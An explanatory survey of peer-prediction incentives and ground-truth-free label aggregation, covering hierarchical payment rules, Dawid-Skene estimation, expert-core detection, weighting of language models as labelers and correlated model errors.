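A weaker result holds even when reading takes no effort. A rule may pay more for some patterns of signals than for others, and the cue may follow the better-paid pattern. Honest grading pays best only if the informative signal follows a pattern that the rule rewards well.

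The guarantees for correlated agreement don't help here, because they assume that each labeler has only one signal about each question.

Collecting vote predictions doesn't solve the problem, because students can predict one another's reports about layout as easily as their reports about quality. The theorem covers only rules that work with any group of three or more, so it excludes the original Bayesian truth serum, which needs a large group. But the serum's scores add up to zero when its two parts have equal weight, so the average student earns nothing whether or not the class reads the essays, and is better off not reading.

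The theorem is about which equilibrium labelers would prefer, but they may not coordinate on it. Gao and colleagues describe the experimental evidence as mixed. In some studies people reported truthfully, but in another they colluded on uninformative reports.

An overseer needs information from outside the reports to rule out the cue. They could check some items against a trusted grader, which a later section covers, or use some knowledge of which signal is deeper.

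### Paying for each level separately

Kong and Schoenebeck take the second approach. They assume that better-informed labelers know what less-informed labelers believe, but not the reverse. The experts in the Africa example fit this assumption, as does someone who has read an essay closely and can also tell what a reader who only checked the grammar would think of it.

Labelers can therefore report several verdicts on the same essay: their own, and those that a more superficial reader would reach. The overseer ranks the verdicts by depth and pays for each level separately:

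Payment = Σₘ αₘ × I(her reports; peer's verdict at level *m* | peer's verdicts below level *m*)

Here I(*A*; *B* | *C*) is the information that *A* gives about *B* to someone who already knows *C*, and αₘ is a weight that the overseer sets for each level. A labeler earns the quality payment only to the extent that her reports improve a prediction of a peer's quality verdict that already uses the peer's verdicts on length and writing.

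For the essays, Kong and Schoenebeck calculate the following amounts of information in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits:

| She reports | Length | Writing, beyond length | Quality, beyond length and writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.6931 | 0 | 0 | 0.6931 |
| Length and writing | 0.6931 | 0.2218 | 0.0041 | 0.9190 |
| Length, writing and quality | 0.6931 | 0.2259 | 0.0115 | 0.9305 |

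A reader who checks only the length and the writing provides 0.9190 of the 0.9305 nats available, or almost 99%. If the overseer paid for total information, the reader would have hardly any reason to read further. In the quality column, however, careful reading provides 2.8 times as much information as checking the writing.

The weights have to make up for the small amounts in that column. For two of the ten readers in the example, judging length, writing and quality takes 1, 2 and 5 units of effort, and for the other eight it takes 1, 4 and 10. (Each figure includes the effort for the levels below.) The overseer wants the cheapest weights that make careful reading worthwhile for the two efficient readers. Kong and Schoenebeck find that these are almost zero for length, 0.5562 for writing and 423.8571 for quality.

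With these weights, careful reading earns 5.00 and checking only the writing earns 1.86. The two efficient readers break even if they read carefully and lose 0.14 if they check only the writing. The other eight would lose either way, so they don't take part, and the overseer pays 10 in total. Doubling the weights would get all ten to read carefully, but it would raise the total to 100.

Giving quality a high weight saves the overseer a lot of money. If every level had the same weight, it would have to be about 261 to make the last 0.0115 nats worth 3 more units of effort. Each efficient reader would then earn about 243, and the other eight would check the writing and earn about 240 each. The overseer would pay about 2,400 in total, unless the overseer also charged readers a fee to take part.

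### Two practical versions

An overseer can't observe these amounts of information directly. With only a few essays, they can use a version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule that estimates chance agreement only from essays that got the same verdicts on length and writing. Two readers who call every well-written essay "good" then get no credit for agreeing on those essays.

This corrects the earlier faulty incentive. When her peers report honestly, a reader now scores about 0.062 per essay for reporting her verdict on quality, and about 0.035 for reporting her verdict on the writing instead. No other way of combining the two impressions into one verdict scores higher than reporting the quality verdict unchanged.

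When there is only one question, such as which state is closest to Africa, chance agreement can't be estimated from other questions, so labelers also forecast what others will report. An expert can report that a superficial labeler would choose Florida and a well-informed one Maine, and then forecast the reports at both levels. The rule rewards accurate forecasts, with a weight for each level, and deducts points if she and another labeler report the same answers but make different forecasts. A member of the crowd can forecast the superficial answers but knows little about the well-informed ones. This version assumes that labelers who have seen the same things will make the same forecasts.

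### What a weight of 424 does to errors

A weight of 424 also multiplies errors in the overseer's estimates. If the overseer misestimates a reader's information about quality by 0.001 nats, the reader's pay changes by 0.42, three times the 0.14 that an efficient reader would lose by checking only the writing.

Real estimates would be much less precise than that. Suppose a reader enters random verdicts on writing and quality for 100 essays. Her verdicts carry no information, but by chance they will show some pattern in relation to a peer's. By a standard approximation, they will appear to provide about 0.03 nats of information about the peer's verdicts on quality, which would earn her nearly 13 per essay. Chance patterns inflate everyone's estimates, but by different amounts. Luck alone would typically change a reader's pay by about 7, while the quality payments for careful reading and for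 checking the writing differ by only about 3.

The version for small numbers of essays avoids this inflation, but it is also noisy. If the overseer compares a reader with one peer per essay, the reader would have to grade about 2,700 essays before the gap between 0.062 and 0.035 was twice the standard error of her score.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) derive a general form of this problem for a related method in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*. The scale of the payments has to be at least the extra cost of careful work divided by the extra information it provides. If that information halves, the scale has to double, which also doubles the effect of any error in estimating the information. Payments are therefore least reliable when a cue already captures nearly everything, as grammar does here.

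### Who has to reach the top level

A labeler can earn the payment for a level only if someone else also reports at that level. Kong and Schoenebeck therefore require that at least two labelers find the top level worthwhile. If only one of the hundred labelers knows about Maine, the overseer has no other well-informed report to compare with hers, and she earns nothing for that knowledge.

When there are many essays, two such labelers have to grade each one. If each essay goes to four of the ten readers at random, only about 13% of essays will reach both efficient readers. The overseer could assign every essay to both of them, but would first have to know who they are.

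The overseer also has to know which verdicts are deeper, or learn it from the reports. In Kong and Schoenebeck's version for learning the levels, each labeler grades many items and submits her own answers, along with any sets of answers she thinks less-informed labelers would give. The overseer groups sets that share a lot of information, then ranks one group above another if a labeler whose own answers are in the first also supplied a set in the second.

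To group the sets correctly, this version assumes that any two sets from the same level share more information than any two from different levels. The essay example breaks this assumption, because two readers' verdicts on quality share about 0.013 nats, while one reader's verdict on quality and another's on writing share 0.0185. Measuring these amounts would take so much data that Kong and Schoenebeck's proof assumes an unlimited number of items. Even with unlimited items, the overseer could not sort the verdicts in this example correctly.

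Experts may also be wrong about what novices think. This costs an expert little directly, because with the weights above, the writing payment is only about 0.13 of her 5. Wrong guesses could do more harm to the quality payment, because the overseer uses them to remove the effect of the writing from it. If the guesses were useless for this, a reader who checked only the writing would earn about 7.8 for appearing to know about quality. The eight less efficient readers, who would otherwise have stayed away, could then profit without reading closely.

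### Getting the shallow verdict from somewhere else

An overseer can collect shallow verdicts directly instead of relying on experts' guesses about novices. Kong and Schoenebeck suggest giving some graders only 15 seconds per essay and paying the others for what they add to those quick verdicts. They also suggest getting the shallow verdict from a machine, and two later methods do something similar.

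Lu and colleagues score written reviews of scientific papers using a predictor model, a language model that estimates how well one answer predicts another. The predictor reads a paper's abstract and one review, and the reviewer's score is the logarithm of the probability the predictor then assigns to another reviewer's text. A review that only restates the abstract adds almost nothing to the prediction, because the predictor already has the abstract. Before scoring, a language model rewrites the reviews in a standard form so that reviewers don't get credit for having similar styles.

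Lu and colleagues tested this on 300 papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020. Average scores fell when they replaced a human review with one by GPT-4, and fell further with one by GPT-3.5. The drop was clearer when the predictor model had also read the abstract. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are far weaker than today's models, so we can't tell from this result how the method would rank a current model's review against a human one.

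Labelers can now also get a quick answer to almost any question from a chatbot. If many of them copy from the same one, they will agree with each other more than careful labelers do. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) have the overseer ask a chatbot to label the items too. They then apply correlated agreement separately to each group of items that the chatbot gave the same label, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", so a labeler earns credit only for agreement that the chatbot's labels don't explain.

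To test this, they took real labels for social media comments and for pairs of chatbot answers, and replaced some of the labelers with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen real labeler outscored a randomly chosen cheat, averaged over many mixtures of cheats:

| Task | Output agreement | Correlated agreement | Correlated agreement beyond the chatbot's labels |
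|---|---|---|---|
| Is the comment hateful? | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Is it offensive? | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Is it toxic? | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Which answer is better? | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The new rule improved on ordinary correlated agreement slightly for the comments and greatly for the pairs of answers. In the worst tenth of mixtures for the pairs, ordinary correlated agreement scored 0.43 or less, which is worse than tossing a coin. The corresponding figure for the new rule was 0.77.

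The overseer's chatbot labels don't remove the cue completely. Zhang and colleagues found that two sets of answers from the same model still had something in common after accounting for a third set, and often much more if the overseer had used a different model from the cheats. Their method can catch labelers who copy or guess on some or all of their items, but it isn't guaranteed to catch someone who does the work and then blends her answers with the chatbot's. They also warn that if models become much better than people at a task, rewarding agreement that the model's labels don't explain may reward people's shared mistakes.

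The same idea could help a rare expert. In the earlier yes-or-no example, experts are a tenth of the labelers, the crowd errs together on 30% of questions, and the ordinary chance correction ranks the experts below the crowd. Suppose a chatbot gives the same answers as the crowd, and the overseer accounts for its answers as Zhang and colleagues do. Crowd members now score zero, because they add nothing to the chatbot's answers. An expert scores 0.42 when the overseer pairs her with another expert and zero otherwise, so she averages 0.042 and ranks above the crowd.

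However, she would get the same score if her tenth of the labelers shared a false theory about those questions and the crowd was right. Accounting for one cue also leaves every other cue in place. Among essays with equally good writing, students could still agree on grades by judging the layout, and Gao and colleagues' theorem still applies to any cues the overseer hasn't thought of. Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge that their assumption can fail if labelers collude on something irrelevant, such as the third letter of the third word, because a careful reader would have no reason to notice it.

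### Finding the levels from people's guesses

Kong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior*, offer a way to find the levels on a single question without knowing them beforehand. They ask people an open question, then ask what they think other people will answer. Respondents can predict one answer, several or none, and don't have to give percentages.

In their model, people can imagine less sophisticated ways of thinking about the question than their own, but not more sophisticated ones. Those who give a more sophisticated answer may therefore predict a less sophisticated one, but not the reverse. Real data never fit this pattern perfectly, so the method finds the ranking of answers by sophistication that fits best. It first counts how many people who gave each answer predicted each of the others. Then, for every possible ranking, it squares the counts for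 predictions of an answer ranked below the person's own and adds up the squares. It chooses the ranking with the highest total.

Suppose all ten people who answer "Maine" predict "Florida", and five of the ninety who answer "Florida" predict "Maine". Ranking Maine first gives a total of 10² = 100, and ranking Florida first gives 5² = 25, so the method ranks Maine first. Because the method compares numbers of people rather than proportions, if only one person answered "Maine", two people who answered "Florida" and predicted "Maine" would be enough to put Florida first.

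One of the test questions was how many times a circle revolves when it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The answer is four, because the centre of the small circle travels around a circle with four times the small circle's radius. But 134 respondents said three, because the larger circle's circumference is three times the smaller one's. The method ranked four first, even though only 16 respondents gave that answer.

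Across four studies, Kong and colleagues compared the top-ranked answer with the most common one:

| Topic | Questions | Top-ranked answer correct | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35 | 29 | 24 |
| The board game Go | 30 | 28 | 23 |
| General knowledge | 44 | 41 | 35 |
| Pronouncing Chinese characters | 43 | 36 | 34 |
| Total | 152 | 134 | 116 |

The method cut the number of mistakes from 36 to 18. Several questions were well-known puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, which suit the method, but it also did well on Go problems that have no famous mistake. Kong and colleagues compared it only with choosing the most common answer, so the results don't show whether it is better than the surprisingly popular method. Compared with that method, though, it is easier for respondents, and the overseer doesn't need to think of the possible answers in advance.

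The method found the right answer to one question even though only three of 82 people gave it. Asked which river forms the border between China and North Korea, 74 people named the Yalu, but three knew that the Tumen forms part of it too. The researchers dropped any answer given by 3% of respondents or fewer before ranking the rest, so they would have dropped the right answer if only two people had given it.

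The studies also show that experts don't always know what novices think. In one problem, 85% of a city's taxis are green and the rest are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time reports seeing a blue one. The probability that it was blue is 41%. People who got this right predicted the common wrong answer of 80%, but not the less common answers of 12% and 20%, which people who answered 80% did predict. This is a problem for a rule that relies on experts to report every less sophisticated way of thinking, but the ranking method allows for it because its model doesn't require people to imagine them all.

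Respondents had no financial reason to predict carefully, since most received a flat fee and only the Go players earned more for correct answers. Someone who wanted an answer to win could also choose it and predict that others would choose its main rival.

An overseer can measure how well the answers to a question fit the model without knowing the right answer, and Kong and colleagues found a better fit on questions where the method was correct. A poor fit is therefore a reason to distrust the ranking, but a wrong ranking can also fit well. The members of McCoy's doomsday sect know what outsiders will answer, and no outsider would think to predict the sect's answer, so the sect would fit the model perfectly and rank highest.

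## Weighting labelers by estimated skill

When labelers answer many questions, the overseer can also look at their records. Ten votes for Maine lose to ninety for Florida if every vote counts the same, but they could win if those ten labelers had shown more skill on other questions. The overseer has to find out which labelers are skilled and decide how much more their votes should count.

### The best weights

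Nitzan and Paroush solved the first problem in 1982 for questions with two options, as *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) recounts. Suppose that labelers make their mistakes independently and that the overseer knows each labeler's accuracy *p*. The overseer will be right most often by giving each labeler a weight of

*w* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

and choosing the answer with the larger total. This weight is the logarithm of the odds that the labeler is right.

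Suppose both answers seem equally likely before anyone votes. A vote from a labeler who is right 95% of the time multiplies the odds of her answer by 95/5, or 19. A vote from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by only 1.5. Seven such votes multiply the odds by about 17 and eight by about 26, so the 95% labeler outweighs seven 60% labelers but not eight. Taking logarithms turns these multipliers into weights that can be added.

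A labeler who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One who is right 40% of the time gets a negative weight, because her vote is evidence for the other answer. If all labelers are equally accurate and better than chance, their weights are equal and the best rule is an ordinary majority vote.

According to *Collective decision efficiency and optimal voting mechanisms* (2015), Ben-Yashar and Paroush extended the result to more than two options in 2001. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, give a simple formula for *K* options when a labeler who errs is equally likely to choose any of the wrong ones:

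*w* = ln((*K* − 1)*p* / (1 − *p*))

With four options, the 95% labeler has a weight of 4.04 and the 60% labelers have 1.50 each. She now outweighs two of them who agree, but not three. Labelers who err independently seldom pick the same one of the three wrong answers, so agreement among even a few of them is strong evidence for their answer. Ai and colleagues also prove that the weighted vote is more accurate than any single labeler, unless one labeler has at least as much weight as all the others combined.

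These weights are no longer the best ones if labelers share their mistakes. In the earlier pool of a hundred labelers, the ninety members of the crowd err together on 30% of yes-or-no questions. If the ten experts are right 99% of the time, each expert's weight is 4.60 and each crowd member's is 0.85. When the ten experts disagree with the crowd, their weights total 46 and the crowd's total 76, so the crowd wins even though the overseer has used everyone's true accuracy. The formula counts the crowd's shared mistake as ninety independent judgments. An overseer who knew that the crowd always answers alike would count its ninety votes as one, and then a single expert could outvote it.

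### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to measure the errors in patient records when nobody knew the patient's true response. If an overseer had the right answers, they could count each labeler's mistakes. If they knew how often each labeler errs, they could work out which answers are probably right. Dawid and Skene's method starts with a guess and goes back and forth between the two:

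1. Guess the right answers, usually by majority vote.
2. Compare each labeler's answers with these guesses to estimate her error rates.
3. Use everyone's error rates to calculate how likely each answer is to be right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The method estimates a separate error rate for each true answer. A doctor might recognise every malignant tumour but also call 40% of benign ones malignant. Her overall accuracy would not show that she is always right when she says "benign".

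If labelers err independently, this can work surprisingly well, and the rates at which they agree show why. Two labelers who are right with probabilities *p* and *r* agree with probability

*a* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

*Towards Group Learning* (2022) uses the same formula for how competent an expert looks to a fallible judge. The formula rearranges to 2*a* − 1 = (2*p* − 1)(2*r* − 1).

Suppose one labeler is right 95% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. She agrees with each of them on 59% of questions, and they agree with each other on 52%. An overseer who sees only these three rates can multiply the two equations that involve her and divide by the one that doesn't:

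(2*p* − 1)² = (0.18 × 0.18) / 0.04 = 0.81

So 2*p* − 1 is either 0.9 or −0.9, and she is right either 95% or 5% of the time. For the others, the same calculation gives 60% or 40%. The overseer has found the skilled labeler without an answer key, even though she seems to agree with her peers only a little more often than chance. Dawid and Skene's method is slower. If it starts from majority answers, its first estimates are 83% for her and 76% for the other two, and later rounds gradually approach the true figures.

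The overseer can't tell from the agreement rates which of the two solutions is right, because the three labelers would agree exactly as often if they all reversed every answer. The overseer therefore has to assume that most labelers are better than chance. *SkillAggregation* (2024), which applies the method to language models that judge answers, builds in this assumption by starting with random values between 0.5 and 1.

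The calculation also needs a lot of data. Over 100 questions, an agreement rate is typically off by about five percentage points. If the overseer measured the last rate as 51% instead of 52%, the formula would give 1.62, which is impossible because (2*p* − 1)² can't exceed 1. With more labelers, the overseer can combine many such comparisons.

### When the crowd makes the same mistakes

In the pool of a hundred labelers, suppose again that the experts are always right. The method starts from the majority's answers. Each expert disagrees with the majority on 30% of questions, so the method rates her 70% accurate, while it rates the crowd nearly perfect. It then reduces the weight of the experts' votes. The second round produces the same answers as the first, so the method stops. The overseer gets the crowd's answers and skill estimates that rank the experts last.

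Baba (2018) says in *Statistical Quality Control for Human Computation and Crowdsourcing* that most methods of this kind strengthen the majority's opinion, and so often fail on tasks that require highly specialised knowledge.

A better starting point wouldn't necessarily help. If the overseer happens to start from the true answers, the method rates the crowd 70% accurate and the experts perfect. In practice an overseer would cap the estimates to avoid infinite weights. With a cap of 99%, the crowd outweighs the experts by 76 to 46, as before, and the method goes back to the crowd's answers. The experts would outweigh the crowd only with a cap above about 99.95%. Even without a cap, Dawid and Skene's model fits the data better if the crowd is right, because then ten labelers have made mistakes instead of ninety.

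The formula for three labelers has the same problem. In a trio of one expert and two crowd members, the expert agrees with each crowd member on 70% of questions, while the crowd members always agree with each other. The formula therefore rates the expert as 70% accurate and the crowd members as 100% accurate. With two experts and one crowd member, it correctly rates the experts at 100% and the crowd member at 70%. In both cases, the pair who always agree get the perfect score, but the pool contains about ten times as many trios with one expert as with two.

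Estimated weights can do worse than no weights. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example with two groups of workers who don't fit Dawid and Skene's model. In this example, the error rate of majority voting falls exponentially, while the error rate of Dawid and Skene's method can't fall faster than polynomially in the number of items.

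### Forecasts from the highest scorers

The 14 forecasting datasets that Wang and colleagues analysed show how much these methods' results vary on real answers. Seven came from the studies by Prelec and colleagues on capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. Wang and colleagues averaged the forecasts of the people with the highest peer prediction scores. They also tested variational inference, a statistical method that, like Dawid and Skene's, treats the true answers as unknowns and models how people's answers depend on them.

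They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which here is twice the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. The column for top scorers uses the scoring rule that did best over all 14 datasets.

| Questions | Majority right | Average of everyone | Average of top scorers | Variational inference |
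|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals (51 people) | 58% | 0.452 | 0.326 | 0.595 |
| Capitals (32 people) | 76% | 0.347 | 0.126 | 0.037 |
| Capitals (33 people) | 74% | 0.347 | 0.114 | 0.000 |
| General knowledge | 61% | 0.480 | 0.434 | 0.841 |
| Skin lesions | 68% | 0.441 | 0.429 | 0.610 |
| Art prices, first panel | 62% | 0.473 | 0.535 | 0.733 |
| Art prices, second panel | 72% | 0.333 | 0.282 | 0.345 |

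Variational inference got essentially every capital right in one group. It did worse than always forecasting 50% in another group that answered the same 50 questions, and on three of the other four datasets. An overseer without an answer key would have had trouble telling the good result from the bad ones, because the method tends to give forecasts close to 0% or 100% whether it is right or wrong.

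Selecting top scorers was safer and improved on the average of all labelers in six of the seven datasets. The improvement was large for capitals and very small for skin lesions. People who know one obscure capital probably know others, so knowledgeable labelers have many chances to agree with one another. The choice of scoring rule made some difference in the first group, where results for the five rules ranged from 0.326 to 0.459.

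The other seven datasets came from forecasting tournaments in which the majority was right on 86% to 96% of questions. The top scorers' average beat the average of everyone in five of these datasets and did slightly worse in two. Over all 14 datasets, the top scorers' average had a mean Brier score of 0.221, compared with 0.290 for the average of everyone and 0.315 for variational inference.

Wang and colleagues prove that, given enough data, their scores rank people by accuracy or by how informative their forecasts are. The proofs assume that questions are alike in advance and that people's signals are independent once the truth is fixed. The proof for the peer truth serum also requires the average forecast to be better than chance. Real crowds don't meet these conditions exactly, but wrong scores do less harm if an overseer uses them only to choose people and then averages those people's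 forecasts. The selection in the small studies was also mild, since the ten highest scorers were half of a panel of twenty.

### A few experts among many guessers

Two other methods look for a small group of labelers who keep agreeing with one another. Li, Baba and Kashima introduced the first in *Hyper Questions* (2017). A hyper-question is a set of ordinary questions that the overseer treats as one. If a labeler answers "A", "B" and "C" to three questions, her answer to the hyper-question is "ABC". The overseer takes a majority vote on each hyper-question, splits the winning answers into answers to the original questions, and takes a second majority vote on each original question.

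Suppose five experts always answer correctly and 95 other labelers guess at random among five options. On a single question, the right answer gets 24 votes on average and each wrong answer gets 19, so luck can easily put a wrong answer ahead. A hyper-question made of five questions has 3,125 possible answers. All five experts give the same answer, so it gets at least five votes. One or two pairs of guessers will match by chance, but five guessers almost never will, so the experts' answer almost always wins.

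Hyper-questions can work even if the other labelers don't guess at random. Suppose experts are 10% of the labelers, and on misleading yes-or-no questions each of the rest chooses the same wrong answer 70% of the time, independently from one question to the next. The wrong answer then gets 63% of the votes on each question. But on a hyper-question made of seven such questions, only about 7% of labelers get all seven wrong, while 10% get all seven right, so the correct set of answers wins. If the non-experts always make the same mistakes, they also give the same answer to every hyper-question and still outvote the experts 90% to 10%.

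Kawase, Kuroki and Miyauchi (2019), in *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing*, look for the experts directly. They draw a network in which each labeler is a point and each pair of labelers has a link that is stronger the more they agree. Experts should form a tightly linked group, which Kawase and colleagues call the expert core. In their small example, three experts and three guessers answer eight questions with five options each. This table shows how many answers each pair had in common:

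| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Guesser 1 | Guesser 2 | Guesser 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | – | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| Expert 2 | 6 | – | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 19 |
| Expert 3 | 7 | 5 | – | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| Guesser 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Guesser 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | – | 2 | 8 |
| Guesser 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | – | 13 |

The algorithm removes the labeler with the lowest total, recalculates the totals without her, and repeats. It removes guesser 1 with a total of 6, then guesser 2, whose total has also fallen to 6, then guesser 3 with 10. The three experts remain, and their lowest total is 11. Removing one more would leave two people with totals of 7. The algorithm keeps the group whose lowest total is highest, so it keeps all three experts. On the last question, a vote among all six labelers gives the wrong answer by three to two, but a vote among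 the experts gives the right answer by two to one.

With real data, Kawase and colleagues measure the link between two labelers by how unlikely it is that they would agree so often if they agreed at the average rate. They also propose a variant called Top-2, which starts with the last two labelers remaining. If these two disagree on a question, Top-2 adds the others one at a time, in reverse order of removal, until two labelers give the same answer.

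They tested the methods on six difficult sets of questions that Li and colleagues had collected from Japanese crowd workers. The table also includes GLAD, a later method based on Dawid and Skene's that estimates each question's difficulty as well as each labeler's ability.

| Topic | Questions | Majority vote | GLAD | Hyper-questions | Majority of expert core | Top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
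| Chinese | 24 | 63% | 54% | 70% | 67% | 75% |
| English | 30 | 47% | 57% | 54% | 40% | 73% |
| Information technology | 25 | 76% | 72% | 83% | 76% | 80% |
| Medicine | 36 | 67% | 69% | 85% | 97% | 94% |
| Pokémon | 20 | 65% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Science | 20 | 55% | 55% | 61% | 65% | 90% |

Altogether, Top-2 got 132 of the 155 questions right, compared with 101 for GLAD and 96 for majority voting. On English, medicine and science, Top-2 also beat the best individual labeler. These are large gains on questions that most people lack the knowledge to answer, and the overseer needs only 20 to 36 questions to get them.

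Kawase and colleagues prove that the expert core is very unlikely to include a non-expert if there are enough questions. For twenty labelers, their proof requires more than 22 million questions if experts are right 80% of the time, each question has five options, and the overseer accepts a 5% chance of failure. But in their simulations with only 50 questions and four such experts among a hundred labelers, Top-2 was right 96% of the time, compared with 37% for majority voting.

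Both the proof and the simulations assume that non-experts guess at random. In the pool where the crowd's ninety members all make the same errors, they agree with one another on every question but with the experts on only 70%. The algorithm would remove the experts first and report the crowd as the expert core.

### Weighting language models

An overseer who asks several language models to label a large dataset has tens of thousands of answers from each model but no answer key. Ai and colleagues use these answers to estimate each model's accuracy, then apply the optimal weights.

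They estimate accuracy in two ways. One finds the accuracies that best explain how often each pair of models agrees, much like the calculation for three labelers above. The other grades each model against the answers from a new voting rule they call inverse surprising popularity, treating those answers as correct.

It begins with a version of the surprisingly popular method that doesn't ask anyone to predict the votes. If two models agree on 80% of two-option questions and one answers "yes", the overseer predicts an 80% chance that the other will say "yes". The overseer averages these predictions over the other models to get an expected number of votes for each answer. The surprisingly popular rule subtracts this number from each answer's actual votes. The inverse rule instead subtracts the votes expected if every model had given a different answer from its real one.

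Ai and colleagues illustrate the difference with four models and two options. Two of the models are always right and the other two toss coins. The only difficult case is when both coin-tossers are wrong, so that the vote is tied:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Actual votes | 2 | 2 |
| Votes expected from the models' real answers | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| Votes expected from the opposite answers | 1.67 | 2.33 |

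The right answer gets fewer votes than the models' real answers predict, so the surprisingly popular rule rejects it. The two perfect models always agree, so a vote from one predicts a vote from the other, and the rule discounts the agreement that shows their skill. The inverse rule rewards that agreement and chooses correctly. This case comes up a quarter of the time, so the surprisingly popular rule is right 75% of the time, majority voting with random tie-breaking is right 87.5% of the time, and the inverse rule is always right.

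With two options, the inverse rule adds the expected votes to the actual votes, while the surprisingly popular rule subtracts them. Adding them helps when agreement is a sign of skill. It would fail badly on the Africa question, because adding the predicted votes for Florida to the actual votes would put Florida further ahead.

### Why majority voting comes out ahead of the surprisingly popular rule

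Ai and colleagues prove a theorem that ranks the inverse rule first, majority voting second and the surprisingly popular rule last. This ranking doesn't contradict the theorem of Prelec and colleagues, although it seems to, because the two theorems cover different situations and compare different things.

Ai and colleagues compare voting rules by the average margin by which the right answer beats its expected votes (for majority voting, the margin over an even split). A rule with a larger average margin is often more accurate, but not always. On UltraFeedback, a dataset in which models choose the better of two chatbot answers, the surprisingly popular rule was more accurate than majority voting for 15 of the 16 combinations of models they tried. It was less accurate for all 16 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

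The theorem also assumes that every model is at least as accurate as random guessing, and that models err independently once the right answer is fixed. In an appendix, Ai and colleagues relax the second assumption by letting some questions be harder than others for all the models. But even on the hardest question, each model must be at least as likely to choose the right answer as any particular wrong one. This excludes the misleading questions that the surprisingly popular method is meant to handle.

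The way Ai and colleagues calculate expected votes matters even more. They first shuffle the order of the options on every question, so that "A" is equally likely to be right or wrong, and then average over the whole dataset. The resulting prediction depends on which models gave which answers and how often those models usually agree, but not on the content of the question. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on two-option questions and err independently. They agree 68% of the time, so if one answers that Philadelphia is not the capital of Pennsylvania, the rule predicts a 68% chance that the other gives the same answer. In Prelec and colleagues' model of this question, a person who gives that answer expects only 29% of people to agree, because she knows that many people mistake Philadelphia for the capital. Ai and colleagues' version of the rule doesn't use such question-specific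 forecasts, so its poor results are weak evidence against asking for them.

### How much the weights helped

Besides UltraFeedback and MMLU, Ai and colleagues used health data from the Indian charity ARMMAN, where models predicted whether a pregnant woman or new mother would listen to an automated health message. They combined one model from each of four families. These are the results for the stronger model in each family, including GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken:

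| Method | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisingly popular | 72.25% | 88.26% | 84.60% |
| Majority vote | 72.21% | 89.32% | 85.24% |
| Dawid and Skene | 73.08% | 90.10% | 85.49% |
| Inverse surprisingly popular | 73.26% | 90.01% | 85.78% |
| Estimated optimal weights | 73.66% | 90.37% | 85.78% |
| Best single model | 73.14% | 91.02% | 85.32% |

Both ways of estimating accuracy gave the same results. The gains over majority voting were small but very unlikely to be due to chance. Out of 109,820 MMLU questions, the weights corrected 1,821 of the majority's mistakes and introduced 659 new ones. The weights were more useful when the models were weak or uneven. With the weaker model from each family, they raised accuracy on the health data from 65% to 74%.

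On MMLU, though, the best single model beat every way of combining the four. With independent errors and the true optimal weights, this could happen only if one model outweighed the other three together, and these models are too similar in accuracy for that. GPT-4o was right 91% of the time and the second-best model 89%, which gives them weights of 3.4 and 3.2. The second-best model and almost any third model that agrees with it would therefore outvote GPT-4o.

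Ai and colleagues also looked at the 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. Majority voting was right on 17.23% of these, the inverse rule on 18.66% and the estimated weights on 24.79%. The weights clearly improved accuracy, but picking one of the four options at random would have scored about 25%. The test is harsh because it includes only questions that at least half the models got wrong.

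## Scoring language models against one another

How much an overseer can gain by combining language models' answers depends on how often the models share their mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two large collections of multiple-choice answers. In one, from 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. In the other, from 349 models, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Pairs of models from the same company shared more mistakes than other pairs. So did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An overseer who replaces weak models with strong ones will probably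 get fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain will be more alike.

Kim and colleagues also treated one model's answers as the answer key and scored the other models against them. Whichever model supplied the key, models less accurate than it scored too high, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. More accurate models scored too low, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong.

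When language models make the same mistakes, a majority vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. For *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Of the models that got a question wrong, 87% on average chose the same wrong option. A majority vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but on 22 questions only one, two or three models were.

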